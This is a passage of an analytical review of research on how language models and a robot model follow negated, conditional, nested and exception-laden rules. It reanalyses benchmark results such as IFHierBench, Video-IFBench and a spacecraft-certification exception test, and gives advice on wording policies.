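The robot could handle the objects, so clumsiness doesn't explain the 31. A robot that ignored the command and picked up food at random would often have avoided the chips by chance. In a simulated version of the test, π0.5 succeeded with only 2.6% of negated commands, which suggests that it usually acted on the object it was told to leave alone. This is understandable, because the model had been trained on these tasks only with positive commands, where the named object was always the one to act on. These results are weaker evidence about chat models, whose training text is full of negated sentences.

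The new training needed no demonstrations of negated commands. It paired each negated command with a positive one that satisfied it in the same scene, such as "place the fries on the plate", and trained a few added layers to make the model's internal representation of the negated command resemble that of the positive one. It also adjusted how the model represented the objects in the camera image. Without this adjustment, the success rate in simulation was 21.4%, compared with 88.5% for the full method. Performance on positive commands hardly changed, with 227 successes out of 250.

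Training on full demonstrations of negated commands did equally well in simulation (88.6%) but took about 180 hours instead of 4.6. Both results show that the failure isn't built into this kind of model. But the method adapts a robot to a chosen set of negated commands, so the 222 successes don't show that it would understand a new prohibition from its owner.

### Agreeing with a negated sentence

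Two audits of moral judgement have produced alarming figures about how models read "not". For *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed with a proposed decision. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. Some prompts proposed that he should rob it, and others that he should not. Elkins and Chun counted a model as endorsing the robbery if it agreed that he should rob the store or disagreed that he should not.

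| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Counted as endorsing, "should" | Counted as endorsing, "should not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 37% | 21% |

Across all the dilemmas, adding "not" appeared to make the small models more than three times as likely to support the action. For the robbery alone, support among the US commercial models rose from 40% to 98%. The other audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), tested 23 models on 14 dilemmas and found the same pattern, with support among small open models rising from 29% to 80%. It describes such answers as effectively endorsing robbery.

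The first two columns of the table suggest a simpler explanation. The small models disagreed with about three-quarters of the proposals, with or without a "not". A model that tends to reply "disagree" will appear to endorse robbery whenever the proposal contains a "not", even if its answer has nothing to do with robbery. To reject robbery in that version, the model has to agree with a negated sentence, which is a different task from following an instruction not to rob a store.

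Human readers confirmed much of this when they checked 198 responses from the first audit. Of the 102 that the scoring counted as endorsements, 39 didn't endorse the action, and 25 of those opposed it. Weighted to represent the full set, the readers' judgments put endorsement at 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". By that measure, the "not" didn't increase support for the action. The sample was small, but it drew much more heavily on negated prompts, where the scoring was most doubtful.

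Elkins and Chun say that they measured opinions about proposals and did not test whether models follow instructions. The evidence on bans also suggests that judging a proposal differs from following an instruction. Gemma 3 4B was one of the four small models that did badly in the audit, but it rarely used a forbidden word in the Taboo experiment. The moral audits therefore shouldn't count as evidence that models disobey prohibitions.

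The two audits do show that agree-or-disagree questions about negated statements give unreliable answers, which matters if one model has to approve what another does. The problem persisted at temperature zero, so it isn't random variation. The audits scored each model by the gap between its highest and lowest endorsement rates over four wordings. Reasoning helped Grok 4.1, whose gaps in the two audits were 20 and 23 points with reasoning and 47 and 48 without it. However, two of the four wordings changed more than the "not", and the same researchers ran both audits, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first.

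### Rewriting without "not"

If "not" causes trouble, one remedy is to state the constraint positively. "Do not pay a refund on a gift card without approval" can become "Get approval before paying any refund on a gift card", which allows the same actions.

Some of the evidence for this comes from reading comprehension. CondaQA is a set of 14,182 questions about passages that contain negation. RoBERTa-large, a small model similar to BERT, answered 54.1% of them correctly in one study. In another, where it also received versions of the negated sentences without the negation, it answered 67.1% correctly, according to figures that Rezaei and Blanco collected. The comparison is rough because different teams trained the two models, which may explain some of the 13-point gap.

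In a more direct test from the robot experiments, Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, look at the scene and rewrite each negated command as a positive one before π0.5 received it. Success with negated commands in simulation rose from 2.6% to 55.7%. They conclude that rewriting isn't an effective solution, since their own training method reached 88.5%, but a gain of 53 points without retraining π0.5 is substantial. Rewriting worked 94.0% of the time when the command excluded an attribute of an object, about as well as the new training, but only 25.5% when the robot had to compare objects.

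Rewriting also lowered the success rate for commands that were already positive from 92.8% to 71.6%, presumably because the small model sometimes changed commands that needed no change. The setup rewrote the command each time the robot requested its next movements, so it had many chances to introduce an error. A person who rewrites a rule once and checks it avoids most of that risk.

Rewording a rule can also narrow it. With a hamburger, fries and chips on the table, "place the fries on the plate" satisfies "place any food except the chips on the plate", but it no longer allows the hamburger. This hardly matters when a robot needs only one acceptable action, but it would be an error in a standing policy. "Place the hamburger or the fries on the plate" is equivalent to the original rule, but only until someone adds another food.

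Models don't always make the requested change either. When Rezaei and Blanco asked Llama 2 and GPT-4 to add or remove the negation in sentences from Wikipedia and leave everything else alone, both kept making other changes that preserved the original meaning. The researchers suspect the models were avoiding false statements. That habit might help when a model paraphrases a well-known fact, but a model has no such knowledge of a shop's refund policy, so the habit can't keep it from reversing a rule.

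For recent language models, the best evidence for positive wording is still the coding-agent comparison on code comments. The rule in that comparison had a positive equivalent because it required a specific action. A rule such as "Do not reveal a customer's address" has no positive equivalent, because the model may say anything else. "Discuss only the refund" avoids the "not" but also forbids much that the original rule allowed.

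## Conditions, nesting and scope

A rule can fail even when every word in it is clear, because the reader may misjudge how much of the sentence a "not" covers or which cases an "if" applies to. The reader may also misjudge the scope of a limit meant for only one part of an answer.

### "Do not mention prices and dates"

This instruction can mean that prices and dates are each banned, or that only mentioning them together is banned. "Don't drink and drive" has the same grammar, and people understand it to ban only the combination. The table applies four wordings to notices that mention prices, dates or both.

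| Wording | Price only | Date only | Price and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not mention prices and dates. | unclear | unclear | not allowed |
| Do not mention prices or dates. | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed |
| Mention neither prices nor dates. | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed |
| Do not mention a price and a date in the same notice. | allowed | allowed | not allowed |

A test can reveal which reading a model has adopted only if the notice mentions just a price or just a date, because a notice that mentions both breaks all four rules.

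The Supreme Court considered this ambiguity in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). The case concerned a law that spares some defendants a mandatory minimum sentence if they do not have more than four criminal-history points, a prior three-point offense, and a prior two-point violent offense. Pulsifer argued that he would be disqualified only if he had all three. According to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, he read "you must not do A, B, and C" as forbidding only the combination. Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update*, a law firm's summary, gives Justice Kagan's counterexample, in which a surgeon who tells a patient not to eat, drink and smoke before an operation isn't allowing the patient to eat and drink as long as they don't smoke.

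The Supreme Court accepted that the grammar allowed both readings and ruled that any one of the three conditions disqualifies a defendant. Context favored this reading, because someone with both a three-point and a two-point offense already has five points, so the four-point condition would never make a difference under Pulsifer's reading. In *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia, Egbert and Lee (2023) used the case to argue that judges should sometimes also consult surveys of ordinary readers. A model given a one-line instruction about prices and dates has no survey to consult and little context.

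Experiments on other ambiguous sentences suggest that a model usually gives one reading without signalling doubt. *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) asked models to translate such sentences into logic, and they tended to produce one interpretation and never the other. On scope, their choices broadly matched people's. But people's preferences changed with the vocabulary, for example between "drink and drive" and "eat, drink and smoke", while Codegen-16B, an older model, mostly stayed at one extreme. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions makes this worse, and most then leaned strongly toward a single interpretation.

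Neither experiment tested a ban on two things, so they don't show which reading a model would choose for prices and dates. They do show that running a prompt many times is a poor way to detect ambiguity, because a model that behaves the same way in all twenty runs may have picked the same reading each time. Asking the model what the rule means is not much better. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which examines whether judges could use models to find the ordinary meaning of legal texts, cites evidence that models' answers depend heavily on the phrasing of the question.

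It is easier to remove the ambiguity. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026), which describes how to turn formal mathematics into readable prose, does this by changing which words are repeated. "It is not the case that n is odd and n is prime" has two readings, but "it is not the case that n is odd and prime" denies only the combination, and "n is not odd and n is prime" denies only the first part. *Attempto Controlled English (ACE)*, a restricted form of English with fixed interpretations, recommends "neither … nor" for banning each item, on the grounds that even "not … or" can be misread. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had a program repeatedly revise rules to make them less ambiguous and, separately, gave models instructions on how to interpret rules. Both methods showed initial promise in making interpretations more consistent.

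Limits have the same problem. "Write the summary and the reply in at most 50 words" could mean 50 words in total or 50 each, so the writer has to say which.

### The parts of a conditional rule

*ComplexBench*, a benchmark by Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, names the ways in which instructions combine requirements. "And" means that all of them apply at once. A "chain" is a series of tasks in which later ones may depend on earlier results. A "selection" gives several branches and a condition that decides among them:

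required output = Y_S(cond)

Here S evaluates the condition and returns the number of a branch, and Y is the output that branch requires. In one example, the model must describe a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The *Mona Lisa* contains no animal, so a description in English fails even if it is otherwise perfect. Any branch can contain further selections, in which case the instruction is nested.

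Wen and colleagues sampled 300 everyday and 300 professional instructions from a large chat service. The everyday instructions were mostly simple combinations, while the professional ones more often included selections and nesting. A shop's refund policy belongs with the professional instructions.

Scoring also has to account for this structure. *LsrIF* (2026), a method for training models on such instructions, leaves inactive branches out of the score, as AgentIF does. Test cases also need to balance the position of the correct branch. Wen and colleagues noticed that their annotators had put the correct branch in some positions more often than others, which could inflate the score of a model that favors those positions, so they rewrote the conditions to make each position correct equally often.

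A condition also needs to cover missing information. If a rule applies to a customer who "is not a member" and the membership field is blank, the model has to decide whether to treat the customer as a non-member. The closed-world reading, a convention from logic, counts anything not stated as false. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave models 120 prompts that left the meaning of negation open, and the two strongest agreed with the closed-world reading on 90. That is too few to rely on, so the rule should state what to do with a blank field.

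### Testing the condition and choosing the action

To follow "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", a model has to test the number and then choose the word. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) looked for these two stages inside three small open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B). Each prompt contained the rule, eight worked examples and a new number.

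They used activation patching, as in the experiment on word bans. While the model answered a prompt in which the number was, say, 7 and the answer "dog", they replaced one layer's state with the state from a different prompt. Some of these other prompts used the reversed rule, which outputs "cat" for large numbers and "dog" for small ones. Reversing the rule pairs the same test result with the other answer word, so the effects of the two can be separated. The last two columns show what Gemma-3-4B nearly always answered after the replacement.

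| Source of the replacement state | Number passes the test | Answer to the source prompt | Replaced at layer 22 | Replaced at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, number 3 | no | cat | cat | cat |
| Reversed rule, number 7 | yes | cat | dog | cat |
| Reversed rule, number 3 | no | dog | cat | dog |

At layer 22, the copied state carried over only the result of the test. A state from a prompt whose answer was "dog" made the model say "cat", because the number in that prompt had failed the test and the original prompt's rule gives "cat" for a failed test. One layer later, the state carried over the answer word itself. In the other two models, these two stages were usually several layers apart.

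In each model, the test stage appeared at a similar depth whether the rule was in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil or Sinhala. In Gemma-3-4B, it also appeared with other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel, and with the answers "flag" and "approve", which are closer to a real policy. The choice of action depended more on particular words. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a small adjustment that switched "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly but had almost no effect on a rule that used "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, the adjustment learned from English still worked 97% to 100% of the time when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, as long as the answers remained "dog" and "cat".

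These results measure how far an edit to a model's internals carries over, not how well the model obeys. The models answered 93% to 100% of the prompts correctly in all six languages, so replacing "refuse" with "decline" in a policy could disable such an edit without making the model any less compliant. The worked examples also make the task easier than following a policy, since the model could infer much of the rule from them. The search for a general mechanism for choosing actions found none, but it covered only simple kinds of adjustment, so one may still exist.

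The distinction mainly helps people who write rules diagnose failures. If the shop's model pays out a gift-card refund because it failed to recognize a gift card, the fix is a clearer definition of the condition or better data, and rewording the action won't help.

### Several branches

Choosing among more than two branches is much harder, at least when the conditions themselves are hard to judge. In *Video-IFBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models about 1,500 instructions for over 700 videos. Some instructions contained several conditional branches and others arranged the conditions in a tree, with only one correct branch or path. The false conditions were often close to the truth, for example saying "screen" instead of "keyboard", and some conditions contained a "not".

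The scores below are the percentage of instructions for which the model did the right task and satisfied every constraint.

| Model | One task | Several tasks | Several branches | Nested branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.3 | 58.8 | 59.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 48.5 | 52.8 | 44.9 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no reasoning | 36.5 | 40.8 | 18.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.7 | 43.2 | 16.9 | 7.6 |

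The columns aren't strictly comparable, because single-task instructions had up to 15 constraints. Comparing Qwen3.5-397B with and without reasoning is more informative. Reasoning raised its score by 12 points on single tasks and by 26 on branches, where the model has to check several conditions before it can answer.

Many of these failures could come from misperceiving the video. GPT-5.4 received only 50 frames of each video, or one every 12 seconds in a ten-minute clip, so its low score is weak evidence of how it handles written conditions. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by keeping the video and the set of conditions the same and changing only the correct branch's position in the list, with an "else" branch also available. The table shows how often the models carried out the right task.

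| Model | Correct branch first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 76.5 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no reasoning | 70.6 | 35.3 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.7 | 66.7 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33.3 | 43.1 | 39.2 |

The conditions were equally hard to see in every column, so perception alone can't explain why Qwen3.5-397B without reasoning fell from 70.6% to 29.4%. The model probably accepted an early condition that looked plausible without properly checking the later ones, which gives the right answer when the correct branch comes first. But Gemma-4-31B did worst when the correct branch came first, and Gemini's drop was small. The percentages fit a sample of 51 instructions per position, which would make Gemini's drop six instructions.

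A second experiment varied the number of branches. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 66.7% of the time with two branches and 56.5% with four, while Qwen3.5-397B without reasoning fell from 58.0% to 39.1%. Some decline is expected, because guessing would be right 50% of the time with two branches and 25% with four. Both models beat guessing by a wider margin with four branches than with two. Qwen's two-branch score is more worrying, because it is only 8 points better than guessing.

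Deeper trees were also harder. Gemini 3 Pro found the right task in 64.6% of trees with 2 to 4 levels and 55.6% of trees with 8 to 14 levels, while Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning fell from 40.5% to 22.2%. Gemini's decline is surprisingly small. If it judged each level independently, 64.6% over three levels would imply about 86.5% per level and only about 20% over eleven levels. The correct path may be shorter than the deepest one, and a false condition near the top lets the model ignore everything under it, so a long policy tree is less error-prone than multiplying per-level success rates suggests.

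Tests of a policy with several branches should include cases where each branch is the correct one, especially the last. A test set of typical customers will mostly exercise the common branch, which writers tend to put first.

### Redefining familiar words

Models also have difficulty following a rule that gives a familiar word a new meaning. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave eleven models the formal rules of a small programming language based on C and asked for the final values of a program's variables. One altered version swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that plus meant minus, "less than" meant "greater than", and "and" meant "or". Another kept the usual operations but represented them with symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in models' training data.

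The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 162 short programs that people had adapted from coding problems.

| Model | Standard rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason | 75 | 3 | 56 |

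Both altered versions require the model to consult the supplied rules, so difficulty with formal rules in general can't explain why swapping hurt most models so much more. They probably reverted to the usual meaning of plus. Most of them understood the notation, since they matched the rules, including the swapped ones, with plain-English descriptions almost perfectly on a multiple-choice test. Earlier experiments found the same gap between explaining a rule and following it.

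Gemini 2.5 Pro can overcome the habit, but only up to a point. On machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% under the standard rules, 26% with swapped meanings and 49% with new symbols.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also stated the same rules in a second formal notation, and some scores changed greatly. With swapped meanings, QwQ 32B scored 71% in the first notation and 7% in the second, while o3-mini scored 41% and 63%. Under standard rules, both models scored at least 98% in either notation. The choice between two equivalent statements of a rule can therefore matter much more when the rule conflicts with a model's habits.

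It is best to avoid redefining ordinary words. If the shop's prompt says that "approved" includes requests still waiting for a manager, the model may keep using the everyday meaning, so "approved or pending" is safer. The experiment used code, and the harm would probably be smaller with policies, where a new definition is seldom the exact opposite of the old one. Invented terms can also cause errors, since unfamiliar symbols lowered most models' scores.

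### Limits on part of an answer

A format can also be nested without involving any condition, and each of its limits still has a scope. For example, a report might need three sections, one of them with two subsections. One of those subsections might have to be a single sentence. If only the "Highlights" section must mention a certain word, a checker that searches the whole report will pass a response that has the word only in another section.

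*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) is a benchmark for such limits, with 600 prompts divided equally among four depths. At depth 0, a prompt might ask for a poem in lowercase. At depth 3, it might ask for a riddle as a JSON object with a certain key. The value of that key must contain another key, which holds a list of exactly three different items, the second in lowercase. Code checks all 35 types of constraint, 10 on structure and 25 on content. At each level, it finds the relevant part of the response and then tests it.

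The table shows the percentage of prompts in which a model satisfied every constraint. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran at high reasoning effort.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63.3 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
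| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 48.7 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Mao and Chen conclude that accuracy falls sharply as nesting deepens, and suggest that models have mostly trained on flat lists of constraints. But more than depth changes from column to column.

### Depth or the number of constraints

The paper doesn't report how many constraints the prompts at each depth contain, but its accuracy scores imply the proportions. A model's overall instruction-level accuracy is the average of its accuracies at the four depths, weighted by the number of constraints at each. The seven models' scores are consistent with this only if depths 0 to 3 hold roughly 8%, 18%, 34% and 41% of all constraints. Since each depth has 150 prompts, a depth-3 prompt has on average about five times as many constraints as a depth-0 prompt.

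Longer lists are harder even without nesting. If GPT-5.5 handled nested constraints as well as flat ones and its failures were independent, its expected accuracy at depth 3 would be

0.867^(41/8) ≈ 0.48

| GPT-5.5 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the number of constraints | 73% | 55% | 48% |
| Measured | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |

By this estimate, the number of constraints accounts for about three-quarters of the fall from depth 0 to depth 3. It accounts for much less of the fall at depth 1, where GPT-5.5 did 24 points worse than expected, and the gap doesn't widen at greater depths. Claude Opus 4.6 follows the same pattern, while Gemini 3 Flash falls further behind its expected score at every level. The independence assumption is crude because failures on real prompts tend to cluster, but clustering would raise the expected scores, so nesting would account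 for more of the fall. For the two strongest models, the effect of nesting seems to come mostly from having any nested structure, rather than from its depth.

GPT-5.5 satisfied 95.2% of individual constraints at depth 0, 59.8% at depth 1, 59.7% at depth 2 and 66.9% at depth 3. The share did not keep falling after depth 1, which supports the view that levels beyond the first don't make constraints harder to follow.

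One possible cause is the outermost format. For example, if the checker can't parse the response as JSON, it can't find any of the parts inside, and every constraint on them fails. The results for each constraint type show that this happened often. Across all seven models, even the hardest type had a pass rate of 53.5%, yet only about 40% of constraints were satisfied overall. An average can't be lower than its lowest component, so the results by type must leave out constraints whose part of the response the checker never found.

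The sample checker passes the whole response to a standard JSON parser, which rejects an otherwise perfect object if the model puts a sentence or code-block markers around it. Mao and Chen don't report how many responses failed for such reasons, so readers can't tell from the paper how much of the fall at depth 1 comes from trouble with nested instructions and how much from extra text around the JSON. This matters in practice because a few lines of code can strip the markers, whereas fixing a misplaced limit inside the structure takes a better prompt or model. The wording of the request for JSON also affects how often models get it right.

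When the checker did find the right part, GPT-5.5 was very good at counting constraints.

| Constraint on one part | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of characters | 90.1% | 68.2% | 28.5% |
| Number of words | 96.7% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| Number of sentences | 98.3% | 95.7% | 62.0% |

In the paper's list of definitions, the character limit is a range, and the word and sentence limits can be minimums, maximums or exact numbers, although the paper calls them all exact counts. GPT-5.5's 96.7% therefore isn't evidence that it can write exactly 40 words on request, which is much harder than staying under 40.

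Mao and Chen also argue that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 held up at depth 3 because they reasoned explicitly about the constraints first. That may be right, but they didn't run either model with less reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before it answers, and it passed only 2.7% of the prompts at that depth.

The prompts are artificial. Their constraints were combined at random, which is why one paired a riddle with a list of sources. In a sample of 606 prompt templates from real software that specified an output format, 411 had at least one nested part, but only 25 had three or more levels. The result at depth 1 is therefore the most relevant to ordinary work.

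### One nested prompt or several simple ones

Someone with a complicated policy can put all of it in one prompt or split it across several. Neither Video-IFBench nor IFHierBench tested the same task both ways, but their results suggest when splitting should help.

Choosing the branch before prompting the model works best when software can test the condition. If the shop's database records whether a purchase was a gift card, a program can check this and send the model only the instructions for that case. The model then can't pick the wrong branch or favor the first in the list. The experiment on the number of branches supports this indirectly, since removing two false branches raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning off by 19 points. When the condition needs judgement, such as whether a customer is threatening legal action, a separate prompt can ask only that question. A wrong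 answer will still lead to the wrong instructions, but the error will be visible in the log.

Splitting up a nested format should help for a different reason. The shop can request each piece of text separately and have a program assemble the JSON, so the model can't break the outer structure. Splitting alone may help only modestly. Five flat prompts have about as many constraints as one depth-3 prompt, and if GPT-5.5 passed each with a probability of 86.7%, it would pass all five 49% of the time, which is better than 35.3% but still poor. Most of the benefit comes from checking each piece and retrying only the ones that fail. One retry per piece would raise the figure to about 91% if second attempts were as likely to succeed as first ones, but that assumption is too optimistic for hard pieces.

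Having several tasks in a prompt isn't a good enough reason to split it. In *Video-IFBench*, Gemini 3 Pro completed about 95% of the tasks both in prompts with up to four tasks and in prompts with more than eight. It did worse as the number of constraints on a single task grew, satisfying all of them 62.7% of the time when there were one to four and 46.9% when there were nine or more. For Qwen3-Omni-30B without reasoning, the figures were 40.1% and 3.5%.

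Some constraints can't be followed when the task is split into separate prompts. A model given only one piece of the notice can't keep the whole notice under 100 words or ensure that no two paragraphs give the same reason. The writer has to either give each piece its own limit, which is stricter than the original rule, or check the assembled notice afterwards. If a later prompt depends on an earlier answer, that answer also has to preserve the policy.

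## Exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions

An exception switches a rule off in certain cases. If a model misses the exception, or applies it where it doesn't belong, it does the opposite of what the writer wanted. A single exception is usually easy to state clearly, but a second "unless" is harder because English doesn't mark which part of the sentence it modifies.

### "A is required unless B, unless C"

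This sentence has two readings. C may cancel the exception B, so that A is required after all, or C may be a second exception to A.

If C cancels the exception: A is required = (not B) or C

If C is a second exception: A is required = (not B) and (not C)

| B | C | C cancels the exception | C is a second exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | required | required |
| true | false | not required | not required |
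| false | true | required | not required |
| true | true | required | not required |

The readings differ in both rows where C is true and agree whenever C is false, so a test set with no cases where C is true can't show which reading a model follows.

Suppose the shop writes, "A refund needs approval unless it is $200 or less, unless it is on a gift card." The shop means that gift cards cancel the exception for small refunds, so a $50 gift-card refund needs approval. But the sentence can also be read to mean that no gift-card refund needs approval, even one of $5,000. Someone who knows about gift-card fraud would probably guess the right meaning, but a model may lack that kind of background for a less familiar policy. The writer has to make the meaning clear, for example by replacing the last clause with "but a refund on a gift card always needs approval".

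### A chain with three exceptions

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on a longer chain. They invented a statute for certifying spacecraft crew, which requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not on orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. An applicant therefore passes this part of the statute if

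(500 hours and a licence) or (60 or over and not orbital) or 1,000 hours

Each model received the whole statute and the applicant's details as labelled values, so it didn't have to extract any facts from prose. It answered each of 68 scenarios three times, and the majority answer counted. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 got all 68 right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 62, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 and GPT-5-mini got 51.

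In all seven of its errors, Opus rejected an eligible applicant. The table lists some of the hardest cases and how many of three runs were right on each.

| Applicant | Reason the applicant passes | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 25, 1,500 hours, no licence, suborbital | over 1,000 hours | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Age 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | 1,000 hours | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Age 22, 1,001 hours, no licence, orbital | over 1,000 hours | 0 | 3 | 3 |
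| Age 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital | meets the basic requirement | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Simpson and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In exemption anchoring, the model finds that the applicant fails the ordinary requirement and then discounts other routes that would be enough on their own. In exception-chain collapse, it mixes up which exception cancels which. Simpson and colleagues think most models treated the 1,000-hour exemption as if it depended on age. That reading would be correct if the last clause cancelled only the restriction on orbital missions, so the mistake resembles the ambiguity in the truth table. In the paper's summary of the statute, veterans are always exempt, which rules this reading out, but the paper doesn't quote the statute itself.

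The 60-year-old in the last row needs no exemption at all. Opus may have treated losing the age exemption as failing the requirement.

Simpson and colleagues reran each of Opus's seven failures ten more times, and it was wrong in all 70 retries, so taking the majority answer from several runs would not have helped. The retries are evidence that Opus's errors on these seven scenarios were consistent, but they don't show that it would fail as reliably on new ones. The paper also says that Opus was wrong in all three original runs of each scenario, which conflicts with the one correct run in the first row of the table.

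Alternative routes alone didn't cause these problems. GPT-5.4 and both Claude models made no errors on 43 scenarios about the English-language requirement for British citizenship, which has several routes but no chain of exceptions. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of chains, because the researchers wrote 20 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed. The models may also have seen the citizenship rules in training, since they are real law.

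### A warning that made things worse

To prevent this mistake, Simpson and colleagues prompted Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently and to watch for chains of exceptions.

| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Correct | Eligible applicants rejected | Ineligible applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 61 of 68 (90%) | 7 | 0 |
| Prompt with the warning | 44 of 68 (65%) | 4 | 20 |

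The warning was accurate, but it made Opus far too lenient about eligibility. Opus accepted applicants with 499 hours when the minimum was 500, and others whose medical certificates had expired. GPT-5.4 made no errors with the ordinary prompt and one with the warning.

This was only one prompt, so a better one might still work. The researchers planned to try worked examples, self-criticism and a separate evaluation of each route, but hadn't run those tests by July 2026. The result is still a good reason to test any repair on cases the model already handled correctly, because the new prompt would have looked like an improvement if they had checked it only on the seven failures.

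### The failures that disappeared

In April 2026, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the same 68 scenarios right, up from 61, under the same model name. Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 to 60, which could easily be chance. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the models changed without any announcement. That is the most likely explanation for Opus, because it had failed so consistently in March. A change in the test software is also possible, because the paper names different scripts for the two rounds, although it says the prompts had the same format.

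The researchers had already found problems of that kind. An earlier version of the paper reported that GPT-5.3 got 27% of one set right, but the software had cut some answers short, and the corrected figure was 64%. They also withdrew a finding on reasoning effort. They had reported that GPT-5.4 at low effort got 7 of 11 insurance scenarios right, but no saved script could reproduce this, and in a carefully logged rerun it got all 11 right.

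All three authors work for Aethis, which sells a rule engine that competes with language models for these decisions, so they have a commercial interest in finding that models fail. To their credit, they published the results that weakened their case. The March figures no longer describe even the model they came from, so they are best read as a record of how models can fail.

The insurance scenarios involve a longer chain of exceptions. A policy on construction projects excludes damage done to reach a defective part, restores that cover for projects of at least £100 million, removes it for design defects, and restores it again for projects of at least £500 million. In March, GPT-5.4 wrongly denied cover for a design defect on a £500 million project but granted it at £800 million, so it had trouble more with the boundary than with the chain. By April it answered all 74 scenarios in an enlarged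 set correctly.

On 20 harder insurance scenarios, GPT-5.4 made no errors at low reasoning effort and one at its default setting, where it did no extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 also made one error, and Claude Opus 4.7 made two. GPT-5.4 at its default setting, Sonnet and Opus all wrongly granted cover in the same scenario. The one-answer difference between GPT-5.4's two settings is too small to show that reasoning helped. The expected answers are also less certain here, because the lead author, who isn't a lawyer, wrote them and no insurance professional checked them.

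### Deciding whether an exception applies

A policy often applies to a conversation, where someone first has to work out whether the condition for an exception holds. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots in areas such as privacy and fraud. The model reads a conversation and a safety policy, then has to list every rule the chatbot broke. An answer counts as an exact match only if it contains all of those rules and no others.

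Each conversation comes with three policies. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditional rules, bringing the total to about 29. The third has 33 rules and expresses the same kinds of relationship through a fictional regulatory framework.

The exceptions are more demanding than the shop's. In one policy, Rule 3 forbids the chatbot from designing a database that avoids consent checks. Rule 20 waives Rule 3 if the user says a boss asked for it, but then requires the chatbot to warn that the boss's authority needs checking. Conditional rules instead make a base rule stricter in certain situations.

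The table gives the percentage of exact matches for some of the ten general-purpose models tested, all at their highest reasoning effort. The estimates assume that a model judges every rule as accurately as in the first policy and that its errors are independent. For GPT-5.5 on the second policy, the estimate is 0.540^(28.7/16.1), or about 33%.

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions: estimated | Measured | Fictional framework: estimated | Measured |
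|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 33 | 35.3 | 28 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 38 | 30.4 | 33 | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 32 | 19.3 | 27 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 | 20 | 30.2 | 16 | 13.1 |

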